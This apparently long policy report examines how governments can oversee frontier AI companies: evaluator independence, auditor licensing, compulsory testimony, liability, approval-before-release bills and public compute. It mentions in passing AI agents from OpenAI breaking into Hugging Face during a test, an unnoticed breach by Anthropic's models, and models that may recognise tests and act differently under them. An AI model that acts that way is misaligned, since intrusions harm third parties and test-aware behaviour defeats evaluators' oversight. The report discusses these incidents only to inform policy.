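METR goes further than most private evaluators to avoid financial ties to AI companies. It accepts no money from them and no donations from employees of frontier developers. Its funders include foundations, individuals and the UK institute, and it has a small contract to advise the EU AI Office. However, it receives free use of the companies' models, which it describes as "significant free tokens".

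These rules have not removed the companies' influence over what METR publishes. METR evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5 under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the public report. METR disclosed this at the top of the report and added that none of its other published reports had needed such approval.

In early 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR test models they used internally and read those models' written reasoning. Outsiders rarely see either. METR wrote a private report for each company, and the companies then decided which confidential evidence METR could use in public, according to METR's summary.

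METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) is unusually open about the compromises involved. It acknowledges that METR's need for good relations with the companies affected the project's design and some of its judgements. One concession was a "silent exit option", which, judging by its name, let a company drop out without public notice. METR also set a fairly high bar for contesting cuts, and some details that supported its main claims were cut without specific mention in the report. METR sent the companies the draft a week before publication to notify them, not to ask for their approval.

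After OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, two METR employees and a contractor from Redwood Research, another AI safety group, spent six days in total at OpenAI's offices. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) opens by stating that, except where it notes otherwise, OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions. This helps readers know whether cuts might have changed the findings, but they still have to trust METR's judgement of what was important and OpenAI's willingness to show METR everything relevant.

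In an older post, *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, METR described its early work with companies as informal and called for outside evaluators to have guaranteed access. Its access has since become much deeper, but it still depends on companies inviting it. An unpaid evaluator that hopes to be invited back has a reason to be lenient, much as a paid one does. METR's openness about its compromises makes its reports more trustworthy, but a less scrupulous evaluator could make the same compromises without disclosing them.

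#### Britain's model credits

The budget that gave the UK institute another £120 million also set aside £100 million for a new AI Biosecurity Lab. AI companies including OpenAI and Anthropic promised up to £200 million more in credits for using their models, according to TechRadar's *The UK government wants to invest £100 million*. At face value, companies would supply up to two-thirds of the lab's resources, but the true share is probably lower because a credit costs the company less than what a customer would pay for it.

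The gift makes sense for much of what such a lab might do. Scientists looking for vaccines or ways to detect an outbreak need capable models, and free use of them leaves more public money for staff and equipment. A conflict arises if the lab has to judge whether a donor's model helps people make biological weapons. The government can still choose the lab's staff and pay their salaries, but the researchers would know that an unwelcome finding was about a company whose credits their other projects relied on.

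The lab's independence depends largely on terms that the government had not explained when it announced the lab. If a company can withdraw unused credits, it can punish criticism. The credits also presumably pay for work on the companies' own servers, where a donor might be able to see what researchers are testing unless the agreement forbids it. And free use of some models gives researchers a reason to neglect models they would have to pay for, such as a competitor's. A safer arrangement would make the credits irrevocable for several years, restrict what the donor can see, and fund every safety test of a donor's models with public money. Funding those tests would not be expensive, since even Zero Energy needed little computing.

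### People who change sides

Public bodies gain a great deal from hiring people who have worked at AI companies. Paul Christiano at the US centre, and Geoffrey Irving and Jade Leung at the UK institute, know things about how developers work that an outsider could hardly learn from documents. But a former employee may keep shares in the company, trust old colleagues too readily or hope to go back.

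Officials also leave to work for the companies. In October 2025 Rishi Sunak, who had launched the UK institute as prime minister, became a paid adviser to Anthropic and Microsoft and said he would give the money to charity. The committee that vets former ministers' jobs told him not to lobby the government for the companies until two years after he left office. Ben Buchanan, a professor at Johns Hopkins University, helped write the voluntary safety pledge that AI companies made to President Biden in 2023 and has since consulted for Anthropic. He told Sanger that the federal government must act again because voluntary pledges are not enough. His statement is only weak evidence of his independence, because Anthropic has also called for federal rules.

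Rules on officials who move to industry mostly restrict what they do after they leave government. American law, for example, permanently bars former officials from representing a company before the government on a specific case they handled. It is much harder to stop an official from going easy on a company in the hope of a job there later.

AI evaluation is too new and too small for good statistics on whether the prospect of a company job affects evaluators' judgment, but researchers have studied the question in other agencies. Haris Tabakovic and Thomas Wollmann (2018) found that US patent examiners granted significantly more patents to firms that later hired them. The examiners were also more generous to other firms that might have hired them, and the patents seem to have been of lower quality, judging by how often later patents cited them. By contrast, Ed deHaan and colleagues (2015)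 found that lawyers at the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US stock market regulator, had generally pursued cases more aggressively if they later joined private law firms, although those based in Washington showed signs of leniency.

The difference probably arises because the two jobs reward different behaviour. Government lawyers win hard cases in public, and law firms pay for that skill, whereas a patent examiner who grants a doubtful patent pleases the applicant and few other people notice. If so, AI evaluators will have more reason to be tough when they can publish their findings, because many employers would pay more for someone known for finding serious flaws. The halt to publication at the US centre may therefore have made staff movement riskier and the centre less informative.

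A ban on hiring from AI companies would protect against bias, but it would exclude most of the people who know how frontier models are made. A government could instead require recruits to sell their shares, stay out of decisions about a former employer for a period, or publish their findings. Each of these rules would reduce the risk of bias while excluding fewer experts. A long ban on returning to industry, however, would probably deter many of the recruits a government needs, because a handful of companies employ most of the experts in the field.

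### Boeing employees and the 737 MAX

Sanger contrasts AI companies with Boeing, which cannot certify its own aircraft. Only the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) can issue the certificate, but Boeing employees do much of the checking on the FAA's behalf.

Congress has allowed this kind of delegation for decades, largely because the manufacturer has the engineers. Supporters of self-policing in AI give the same reason. In March 2019 the FAA's acting head, Daniel Elwell, told senators that doing all the work inside the agency would take about 10,000 more employees and another $1.8 billion.

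The FAA used to appoint individual company engineers, who reported to the agency. From 2009, Boeing chose its own representatives under a new system, who reported to Boeing managers. About 1,500 Boeing employees worked in this system, while the FAA office that supervised them had a few dozen.

The 737 MAX entered service in 2017 with flight-control software that could repeatedly push the nose down because of one faulty sensor. The software contributed to crashes in Indonesia in October 2018 and Ethiopia in March 2019, which killed 346 people. The House Transportation Committee investigated for 18 months and published its final report in September 2020. It found that a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond when the software activated unexpectedly in a simulator, a delay the pilot considered catastrophic. Several of Boeing's representatives knew about this, but the committee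 found no evidence that any of them told the FAA.

The committee also obtained a 2016 Boeing survey of its representatives. Of those who replied, 39% perceived potential "undue pressure", and 29% were worried about the consequences of reporting it. The representatives had the expertise and access that public AI evaluators lack. But Boeing selected them, paid them and controlled their careers, and the agency that relied on them did not hear about an important result.

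The case does not show that all delegation fails. US passenger airlines went almost 16 years, from 2009 to 2025, without a major fatal crash, while manufacturers' employees did much of the certification work. The committee also criticised FAA managers for overruling their own specialists in Boeing's favour, so having the agency do all the work itself might not have been enough. In December 2020 Congress kept delegation but required the FAA to approve each representative, and prohibited managers from interfering with the representatives' work.

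Some differences between aircraft and AI make self-policing by AI companies look worse than Boeing's. Boeing's representatives apply detailed public standards developed from a century of accidents, and the FAA can refuse to certify the aircraft. AI companies' internal teams have no agreed standards to apply, and no regulator has to approve their products. A plane crash is also impossible to overlook, while one of the breaches by Anthropic's models went unnoticed for months. In the companies' favour, an aircraft design lasts for decades and a model may last for months, so an approval process as slow as the FAA's would often finish after the model was out of date.

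### Drug reviewers and company fees

American drug companies pay for much of the government's review of their products. They have paid fees to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) under a law passed in 1992, and these fees now cover roughly two-thirds of its spending on human drug review. The fee for an application that includes clinical trials is more than $4 million.

The arrangement differs from Boeing's in almost every other respect. A company pays the same fee whether the FDA approves or rejects its drug. It cannot choose or dismiss the reviewers, who are public employees whose salaries do not depend on keeping any one company as a client. It also cannot sell the drug until it has submitted its trial results and received approval.

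Industry still has some influence through the terms of the fees. Congress renews the fees every five years, after the FDA has negotiated performance goals with the companies, including deadlines for decisions. In a 2008 article in the *New England Journal of Medicine*, Daniel Carpenter and colleagues found that drugs approved in the two months before a deadline were several times more likely than others to leave the market later for safety reasons. FDA officials disputed some of the data. Also in 2008, Tomas Philipson and colleagues estimated that faster access to drugs under the fee law had saved 140,000 to 310,000 years of life, while the drugs later withdrawn for safety reasons had caused the loss of at most about 56,000. Both findings could be right, because faster review may have helped patients overall while the deadlines led to some bad approvals.

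The drug example suggests that, for AI, company money is a smaller problem than company control over the examiner. Six companies could fund IFP's "equipped" version of the US centre for $14 million a year each. But drug fees come from hundreds of firms, while an AI levy would come from a few, so losing one would remove a large share of the budget. Drug reviewers can also rely on randomised trials, which both they and the companies accept, but AI evaluators have no test of comparable authority. And a developer can alter a model after evaluators have examined it, whereas an approved drug's chemistry does not change.

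### Licensing and assigning auditors

California has begun to regulate private AI auditors. In September 2026 Governor Gavin Newsom signed two laws, AB 1405 and SB 813. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who wrote AB 1405, said the industry could not be left to "grade its own homework", according to CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*.

From January 2029, anyone who audits an AI system's compliance with California law must register with the state. Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* (2026) lists the conditions. Auditors may not review their own earlier work or take on an audit if a financial or personal interest would be likely to affect their judgement. They may not assign anyone who, within the previous 12 months, was responsible at the company for the matter being audited. They must describe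 the audit's limits in their reports and keep their records for at least ten years. The state can deregister auditors who break the rules.

The second law creates a voluntary higher grade, the Independent Verification Organization, for auditors who can show expertise in AI risks. These organisations must report each year on their methods and any funding that might affect their independence. BSA, the software industry's trade group, objected that the bill set few objective minimum qualifications for them. That is a serious weakness in a field with so few experienced evaluators, since a licence could give a poor audit more credibility than it deserves. The state agency can still fix this when it writes the detailed criteria, due by May 2027.

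Neither law requires a company to have an audit, but an audit may help a company in court, where it will be "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a claim that the company's model caused harm. The company still chooses and pays the auditor. Auditors know that a developer that wants a favourable report can look for the most lenient firm on the register.

Jack Clark, who later co-founded Anthropic, and Gillian Hadfield proposed a stronger form of licensing in *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2019). A government would decide what results it wanted and license private regulators to achieve them, and each AI company would have to hire one. The proposal would bring private expertise and money into oversight, but competition for clients could reward leniency here too, unless the government checked the results closely enough to revoke the licences of regulators that fell short. To do so, the government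 would need some of the in-house expertise that the proposal is meant to replace.

A public body could instead assign the auditors. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan tested this with pollution audits in Gujarat, India, and reported the results in 2013. Factories there normally chose and paid their own auditors, who often reported pollution just below the legal limit when it was above it. For about half of the 473 plants in the experiment, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and had other engineers repeat some of the measurements. In the second year they also paid auditors more for accurate reports. Auditors under the new system were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant met the limit, and the plants they audited then reduced their pollution.

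This is strong evidence that auditors can become much more honest when their clients no longer control their income. The experiment changed several things at once, so it can't show how much of the gain came from random assignment alone. It would also be harder to copy for AI, because repeating a model evaluation may take weeks and need specialists whom only a few organisations employ, whereas an engineer can remeasure a chimney's emissions in an afternoon. With so few qualified evaluators, a regulator might have to choose from a short list and pay some of them to train others. Random assignment also wouldn't give auditors access, and they would learn little from a company that is free to refuse them entry.

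## Whether legal powers can make up for missing expertise

A regulator that knows less than a company can still make the company answer questions, pay for harm or prove that its product is safe. Members of a Canadian parliamentary committee asked David Krueger, a machine-learning professor at the University of Montreal, how government could match AI companies' technical competence. According to the transcript on openparliament.ca, he said the imbalance in talent would take a long time to correct, because investors who expect superintelligence to make trillions of dollars are paying for the companies' high salaries. He thought the first step was probably to hold companies accountable and regulate them more seriously.

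Krueger's advice is sound only if legal powers work before the experts arrive. That depends largely on the burden of proof, the rule that decides which side loses when the evidence is inconclusive. An agency that cannot work out what a model does will lose if it must prove that the model is dangerous, but not if the company must satisfy it that the model is safe. The table compares four powers on this point.

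| Power | Who loses if the evidence is unclear | What officials still need to judge | Who could judge it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compulsory answers under oath | Usually the government, which must still prove that the company broke the law | Which records to demand, and whether the answers are complete | A generalist agency with some hired experts |
| Protection for whistleblowers | Often the employer, in a dispute over a dismissal | Whether the reported danger is real | A court for the dismissal, a specialist for the danger |
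| Liability for harm | Usually the victim | Whether better precautions would have prevented the harm | A court with expert witnesses |
| Approval before release | The company | What counts as good evidence of safety | Only a specialist body |

### Compulsory answers

In mid-October 2026 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection and competition agency, sent Anthropic and OpenAI civil investigative demands, which work like subpoenas. The agency can issue them before it decides whether to sue. The FTC wants records on safety incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy, and each demand is more than 50 pages long, according to The News International's *OpenAI, Anthropic subpoenaed by FTC over AI safety incidents and consumer harms*. Later that month it demanded testimony from Anthropic executives and people at other AI companies, which it did not name, according to Asianet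 Newsable's *US FTC Escalates AI Safety Investigation, Demands Testimony From Anthropic Executives*.

A company that ignores a legal demand for information risks a court order, and an executive who lies under oath risks prosecution. Investigators can use these powers to get truthful answers to questions they could not have answered themselves. Lawyers can use many of those answers without technical help. For example, the FTC can sue over deceptive practices, and its staff can look for deception by comparing what a company told customers with its incident reports from the time.

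Another part of the investigation is harder for generalists. The FTC is asking whether the companies took reasonable precautions against models that behave unpredictably, which requires knowing what a careful developer would have done. It also has to demand the right records, because a demand limited to incidents could miss the training records needed to explain them. Krueger told the committee that independent experts need to see how a company built a model, what data and training methods it used, what safeguards it applies and how it monitors use.

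The FTC normally keeps the material it collects confidential unless it brings a case, so the public may learn little from the investigation. Its chairman, Andrew Ferguson, also sits on Trump's Super Intelligence Force. Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures* says the Force appears more interested in American industrial leadership than in regulation. But Ferguson has suggested that developers should be liable when agents they instruct in cybersecurity tests hack somebody.

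Congressional committees can also compel testimony, without a new law or the president's signature. Democrats take over those committees in January 2027, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. Lau and colleagues report that incoming chairs have promised to investigate AI companies. A public hearing in which each member has five minutes is a poor way to test a technical claim, but committee lawyers can also question witnesses for hours in private.

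#### The European Commission

The Commission's powers go further than the FTC's, because the AI Act gives it rules written for these models. Since August 2026 it has been able to fine a developer for supplying incorrect, incomplete or misleading information, or for refusing access to a model, even if the model is harmless. The maximum fine depends on the developer's turnover in the previous year, and for Anthropic in 2026 it would be about $138 million, compared with $1 million per violation in California.

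The act also shifts the burden of proof to developers in two cases. A developer whose model crosses the compute threshold must submit substantiated arguments if it disputes the presumption of systemic risk. A developer that has not signed the code of practice, such as Meta, must show that it complies by other adequate means. The Commission can reject an unconvincing explanation without disproving it, although the company may appeal to the EU's courts.

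Staff at the AI Office still have to decide what is convincing. Outside experts and the scientific panel can supply knowledge the staff lack, but the office has held its enforcement powers for only four months, so it is too early to tell how well this works. The act requires developers to notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the compute threshold, but they do not need its approval or a reply before selling the model.

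### Whistleblowers

An employee who reports a danger gives the government some of the expertise it lacks. The employee already knows which records matter and what they mean, and the government can learn this without matching company salaries.

California protects employees whose job is to assess or manage the most serious risks when they report a specific and substantial danger to the state's attorney general, to federal authorities or inside the company. An employee who sues over a dismissal must show that the report contributed to it. The company must then prove, by "clear and convincing" evidence, that it would have dismissed them anyway. A court can settle that dispute from emails and dates without understanding the model. Whoever receives the report still needs a specialist to judge whether the danger is real, but one specialist with a detailed tip can do more than a large team that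 does not know where to look.

Congress has made little progress on similar nationwide protection. Obernolte's AI Whistleblower Protection Act has been in a House committee since May 2025. A larger package introduced in April 2026 includes support for whistleblowers, but no committee has taken up either bill for debate and amendment, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026).

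Protection against dismissal may also be too weak for employees with millions of dollars in unvested shares. Until May 2024, OpenAI pressed departing staff to sign agreements not to criticise the company, or risk losing shares they had already earned. It dropped the practice only after the news site Vox exposed it. A reward could offset some of the potential loss. The Securities and Exchange Commission pays whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the money it collects in large cases, but AI safety laws have no comparable scheme, and fines of $1 million would be too small to fund a tempting reward.

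In September 2026 an Anthropic researcher, Jacob Coxon, resigned and warned publicly that people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. His warning added to the pressure on Congress, but he was reporting colleagues' opinions. A regulator could do more with a narrower disclosure, such as a test result that managers had left out of a safety report.

### Liability for harm

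Under ordinary negligence law, a person harmed by a model has to show that the developer failed to take reasonable care and that this failure caused the harm. Both are hard to prove when the developer holds the evidence. But once a case begins, the victim can usually obtain internal documents and question employees under oath, and each side can hire experts to explain the documents to the judge or jury.

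Eight state attorneys general are using this process against OpenAI. They sued on 14 October 2026, after Florida brought its own case in June. According to Tech Policy Press' *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (October 2026), they allege that the company presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not, and that the chatbot encouraged delusions and gave dangerous medical advice. OpenAI says it has built strong protections for younger users. Because these are consumer protection cases, the states can focus on what OpenAI said and what it knew. They will have to prove their allegations, and a trial could be years away.

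Legislators can make a victim's case easier to prove by imposing strict liability, under which the victim doesn't have to show that the developer was careless. In a case like the breach at Hugging Face, the court would need to know whose agent broke in and what damage it did, but not why the model behaved as it did. The SAFE AI Act, a draft bill from two House Democrats and a Republican, would make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026).

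They can also tell courts to presume facts in the victim's favour. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, due to apply to products put on the market after 9 December 2026, treats software as a product. If a manufacturer fails to disclose evidence that a court has ordered it to, the court presumes the product was defective. It can do the same where technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the victim shows a defect is likely. Only individuals can claim compensation under the directive, so a company such as Hugging Face could not use it.

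Liability requires the least expertise from the government because much of the work falls to the victims' lawyers, but it applies after the harm is done. A developer that caused a catastrophe might owe more in damages than it could pay, and victims of an engineered disease might never learn which model had helped create it. The threat of damages is therefore likely to work better against frequent, traceable harms than against the rare disasters that the public evaluation bodies are meant to prevent.

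### Approval before release

The thalidomide case shows how much it can help an agency when companies bear the burden of proof. In September 1960 an American company applied to sell the sedative, which was already popular in Europe. The law required the company to show that the drug was safe, but applications were approved automatically after 60 days unless the FDA objected. Frances Kelsey, the FDA reviewer, did not have to prove that thalidomide was harmful. She kept returning the application as incomplete, which restarted the clock each time. By the time the company withdrew it in March 1962, doctors in Europe had linked the drug to severe birth defects in thousands of babies. Congress abolished automatic approval later that year.

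Kelsey was also a physician and a pharmacologist, and she knew what was missing from the file. Someone without her training might have accepted the file. An approval system needs some experts of its own, though it can manage with far fewer than the companies employ.

OpenAI's proposal for federal regulation, published in June 2026, would give the government a weaker position than Kelsey's. The US centre would have to evaluate each frontier model before release but could not stop the release, as Khan (2026) points out in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, a close reading for the think tank Institute for Security and Technology. If the centre missed the deadline, the developer could go ahead. The requirement's strength would therefore depend on the centre's capacity to finish on time, and understaffing would favour the companies. A week after OpenAI's proposal, Anthropic proposed that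 government should be able to block or reverse the release of a model that fails its tests.

Khan also points out that there is no agreed method for measuring whether humans could lose control of a model, or how far AI has begun to improve itself. Putting the burden of proof on companies cannot solve this problem. If a company had to prove its model safe in these respects, an honest reviewer would have to reject every application or accept weak evidence. The problem may get worse as models become more powerful. Nat Purser of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, which wants compulsory audits, says in the Associated Press article *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) that it is becoming harder to understand why models act as they do.

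#### The bill that the Senate blocked

On 29 September 2026, the day of the White House Accord, Senator Mark Warner asked the Senate to pass the Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act. The bill would create an AI Safety Board in the Commerce Department to set enforceable standards. According to Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026), developers would have to report safety incidents within 30 days, or 72 hours if there was an imminent threat to national security, and give the board access to new models at least 45 days before release. By comparison, the UK institute had four days with GPT-6.2 Astra.

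Warner asked for unanimous consent, a fast procedure that fails if any senator objects. Ted Cruz, the Republican chairman of the Commerce Committee, objected, so the Senate has never voted on the bill's merits. Cruz said the bill would give the board and the department too much authority, and he wanted a role for "independent judges". Warner promised to keep pushing the bill (Belmore, 2026, *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection*), but it will lapse in early January unless Congress passes it first.

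Cruz had been negotiating a different bill with John Thune, the Republican majority leader, and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar. Reuters' *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026) describes a "duty of care" under which the Commerce Secretary could ask developers to prove they were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm, and could send government auditors to test their products. A company could challenge an order blocking a model in federal court. Warner told Reuters that much of the bipartisan bill dealt with reporting incidents after they happened, and that Congress needed to prevent them. The talks had stalled by the end of September (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*). In November Cruz hoped for agreement in the next Congress (WFTV's *Senator proposes select committee on AI as Democrats hope to move quickly*).

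The table shows where the main bills stood in early December.

| Bill | Who would check models | What the government could do | Position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warner's bill | A new board in the Commerce Department | Enforce standards and require early access | Cruz blocked the request to pass it on 29 September |
| MONITOR Act | Independent private verifiers | Refuse approval for release | New Senate bill from Adam Schiff, a Democrat |
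| SAFE AI Act | Government evaluators inside the companies | Block an unacceptably dangerous model | Discussion draft with one Republican sponsor |
| FRONTIER Act | Independent private verifiers | Stop dangerous models, with no binding federal safety standards | Lori Trahan, a Democrat, has revised it, and her Republican co-author has not joined the new version |
| AI Kill Switch Act | The Homeland Security Department, after an incident | Order a slowdown or shutdown | In a House committee since July |

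With private verifiers, the government could hire fewer evaluators, but officials would still have to license the verifiers and notice when they did poor work. Under the July version of the FRONTIER Act, a new under secretary would have 180 days to write rules for this, according to Rep. Lori Trahan's office (2026). Khan suggests that with only about five leading developers, government testing could be more independent than a new private industry and quicker to set up.

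Any of these bills would probably need enough Republican votes to override a veto, because Trump suggested in September that existing powers were enough and that he would not sign new rules. An override takes two-thirds of each chamber, so at least 11 Republican senators and about 30 Republican representatives would have to join the Democrats.

### Officials who cannot interpret the answers

Critics of this approach object that powerful but ignorant officials will believe false answers or make pointless demands, and both happen. Software in Volkswagen's diesel cars recognised official emissions tests and cleaned up the exhaust only while a test was running. In 2014 researchers at West Virginia University found that the cars emitted far more pollution on the road than in the tests. When American regulators asked why, Volkswagen blamed technical faults and recalled about 500,000 cars for a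 software update that achieved little. The company misled the regulators for more than a year, even though they had full legal authority to demand the truth.

The AI Kill Switch Act shows the danger of a badly aimed demand. Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced it two days after OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face breach. The bill covers only systems offered to customers and excludes incidents in structured testing. The breach began in a test and involved an unreleased model, so the bill might not have covered it. Lieu has a computer science degree, so simple ignorance is an unlikely explanation. He may have lacked details about how companies test their models, and he had little time.

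Defenders of legal powers reply that courts and agencies have long dealt with subjects they do not understand by hiring experts and letting opponents attack each other's evidence. When the US government and a group of states sued Microsoft in 1998, one issue was whether the company could separate its web browser from Windows. The government hired Edward Felten, a Princeton computer scientist, who wrote a program to remove access to the browser. Microsoft played a video in court that supposedly showed his program slowing Windows down. Felten's team noticed inconsistencies in the video, and when the government's lawyer questioned a Microsoft executive about them, the executive had to concede that it was unreliable. The judge could see that the demonstration had failed even though he was not a software expert.

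Hiring experts for short periods also makes the pay gap much less important. At Anthropic's average recorded cost per employee, three experts would cost less than $1 million for three months. It would be harder to find three who know frontier models, own no shares in a developer and don't hope to work for one.

The Volkswagen case supports this reply. Californian engineers tested the recalled cars and found that they still polluted. State and federal regulators then refused to approve Volkswagen's 2016 diesel models until the company explained the results, and in September 2015 it confessed. The regulators had not worked out how the software cheated. They needed enough skill to know that the company's explanations were wrong, and a power that made continued evasion expensive. AI evaluators face a similar problem, because a model may recognise a test and behave differently during it.

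The comparison with Microsoft has limits. In that trial, Microsoft faced an opponent with its own expert, its own copy of Windows and months to prepare. When a company asks an agency to approve a model, there may be nobody else to challenge its evidence. A right to take the decision to court, as in the Cruz negotiations, would mostly help the company, unless outside experts could see the evidence and argue against release. The Microsoft case also took more than three years to settle, much longer than a frontier model stays at the frontier. Judges can act faster when they only have to decide whether to pause something, as one did in March 2026 when she blocked the Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic.

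### Delay and the advantage to large companies

Opponents of approval powers argue that inexpert reviewers will keep useful systems from the public. A reviewer who approves a dangerous model will be blamed for it, but few people will notice the medical research a delayed model would have made possible. Reviewers who are unsure of their judgement have even more reason to delay. After Congress tightened drug approval in 1962, the number of new drugs each year fell by more than half, and the economist Sam Peltzman argued in 1973 that the law was responsible. New drugs became rarer in Britain too, so he probably overstated the law's effect, though few economists think it had no effect.

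Senator Rand Paul made a related argument in September 2026 when he blocked another kill-switch bill, sponsored by fellow Republican John Kennedy. According to Anews' *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026), Paul warned that an open-ended requirement could cover search engines and software that checks prescriptions, and he proposed a committee to study the risks first. Kennedy replied that another study would only cause delay. Paul's criticism is strongest against vague definitions, which legislators can narrow.

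The government's conduct in June 2026 is better evidence for the opponents. Besides imposing export controls on Anthropic's models, it asked OpenAI to limit the release of GPT-5.6 to approved partners. Members of both parties questioned the legal basis of the controls, a legal technology firm sued, and the Commerce Department lifted them by the end of the month (Lau, Frame and Lennett, *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026). In August, Senator Mark Warner and four other Democratic senators complained that the standards for judging a model's risk were opaque (Office of Sen. Mark Warner, *Warner, Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight*, 2026). Customers lost access to a widely used product, and neither they nor the developer could tell what would have satisfied the government. A statute with published criteria would be better, even if the people applying it had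 no more expertise.

Large companies can also afford the approval process more easily than their challengers. Khan compares audits and evaluations to a tollbooth that a start-up reaches just as it tries to join the frontier. OpenAI called for licensing of powerful models in 2023, according to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*. A market leader that asks for licensing may hope to keep rivals out.

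Size thresholds resolve much of this objection. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary on the July version of the FRONTIER Act, explains that a developer would need an annual audit only if it had $50 million in revenue and had spent $1 billion on AI development over three years. A company that can spend $1 billion on development can afford an auditor. Smaller developers that trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations would still have to publish reports and disclose incidents.

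Thresholds do not reduce delays for the largest companies, which make the most capable models. OpenAI released major models in July, September and November 2026, so a 45-day review would take up most of the two months between releases unless it overlapped with the company's own final tests. A review that long would be hard to justify if there were too few evaluators to use the time. The SAFE AI Act would postpone most of its requirements for 18 months, which Hashim and colleagues consider far too long given the pace of AI. The US centre might need most of that time to hire and clear its evaluators, and OpenAI, at its recent pace, would release about nine more models before they started work.

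## Whether public development would give the public more oversight

Companies still build the models under laws that make them answer questions or wait for approval. A third option is for public bodies to build them, so that the people who understand frontier systems already work for the public. Supporters' proposals range from paying for university researchers' computing to putting all frontier development under state control.

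### Four kinds of public development

The most modest proposal is public compute for researchers. A government pays for chips and scientists apply to use them, while companies keep building the largest models. Ellen Zegura is the acting head of computer science at the National Science Foundation (NSF), the main American funder of basic research. She concedes in FedScoop's *NSF's AI agenda* that the agency will be "priced out of" the most powerful machines, but argues that researchers must still be within "shooting distance" of them, because otherwise they couldn't take a new idea from a small test to a large one. Henna Virkkunen, the European Commission's head of technology policy, calls access to large-scale computing "a strategic necessity for Europe" in ITPro's *Applications open for EU AI gigafactories*.

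A government can also pay for an open model, as Switzerland has done with Apertus. Blick's *Apertus 2.0* reports that Imanol Schlag, who helps to lead the project, argued for it in Zurich in October 2026 by saying that access to foreign AI is not guaranteed. The article gives the American export controls on Anthropic's models in June as an example. Nobody can switch off a model that users have already downloaded, and outsiders can study how its developers made it.

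Others want an international laboratory, often called a "CERN for AI" after the particle physics centre near Geneva. Gary Marcus, a psychologist and prominent critic of the AI industry, proposed one in 2017, and Holger Hoos, a computer scientist, has campaigned for one alongside a network of European researchers. Countries could pool money to pay for work that few can afford alone, and no single company or government would control the results. CERN's founding convention bars it from military work and requires it to make its results generally available. In 2023 Jason Hausenloy, Andrea Miotti and Claire Dennis proposed a stricter version, in which the laboratory would be the only place in the world allowed to develop the most advanced AI.

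The most far-reaching form of public development is state control. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in 2024 that the US government would have to take charge of frontier development. He thought that companies could not keep their models safe from foreign spies, and that a technology with decisive military power belonged under a constitutional chain of command rather than a company's chief executive. Later that year the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended an AI programme modelled on the Manhattan Project.

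### What governments are paying for

Nobody has founded the international laboratory, and the US government has not taken over its frontier AI companies. Public computing and open models exist, but on a much smaller scale than the companies' work.

NSF started a pilot of the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) in January 2024. It gives researchers access to computing, data and models from public agencies and more than 25 private partners. About 900 research teams and educators used it in the first two and a half years (Bruch, 2026, *Strengthening America's AI Ecosystem*). In September 2026 NSF awarded $35 million over five years for an operations centre, which the San Diego Supercomputer Center will lead. The centre will run a single website for users, train them and coordinate the organisations that supply the computing, so its $7 million a year is mostly for staff and software.

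NAIRR still has no permanent legal status, although senators from both parties have reintroduced a bill to give it one, according to MeriTalk's *NSF Launches Operations Center for National AI Research Resource*. The president's 2027 budget would also cut funding for NSF, NAIRR's parent agency, from about $8.8 billion to $4.0 billion, according to Liu's (2026) *Trump’s $293 Million Bet to Supercharge Science Faces Spending Headwinds*.

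The Energy Department's Genesis Mission, which President Trump launched in November 2025 to speed up science with AI, is far larger. Federal agencies have committed more than $5 billion and companies another $2.5 billion, partly in computing and access to models, according to FedScoop's *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funding*. The first supercomputer dedicated to it, Lux, opened at Oak Ridge in November 2026. TechRadar's *AMD opens up its new Lux supercomputer* (2026) calculates that Lux has just over 4,000 AMD chips. Each is probably equivalent to two or three Nvidia H100s, so Lux has around 1% of the computing power that Anthropic was using at the end of 2025. Early projects concern fusion plants, new materials and river forecasts, and none is an attempt to build a rival to Claude or ChatGPT.

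Even this public machine is partly private. AMD paid a share of its cost, and the Oak Ridge Leadership Computing Facility reserves half the computing time for paying users, including AMD. Argonne National Laboratory, near Chicago, wants to build a centre with about 100,000 chips but expects private investors to supply at least $6 billion for the first phase, according to *Argonne Seeks Industry Input on National AI Supercomputing Center* (Smith, 2026).

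Britain's largest public machine for AI research, Isambard-AI in Bristol, has 5,448 Nvidia chips, less than 0.5% of Anthropic's total. The government also buys stakes in British AI firms through its Sovereign AI Fund. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) announces £60 million more for the fund and £60 million for a scheme that pays firms to solve problems in health care and AI security. The trade association techUK puts the second sum at £80 million in *Budget Bytes* (2026) and calls the Sovereign AI money modest by global standards. A public fund that owns part of a company may learn things that a customer would not, but it has no general duty to tell the public.

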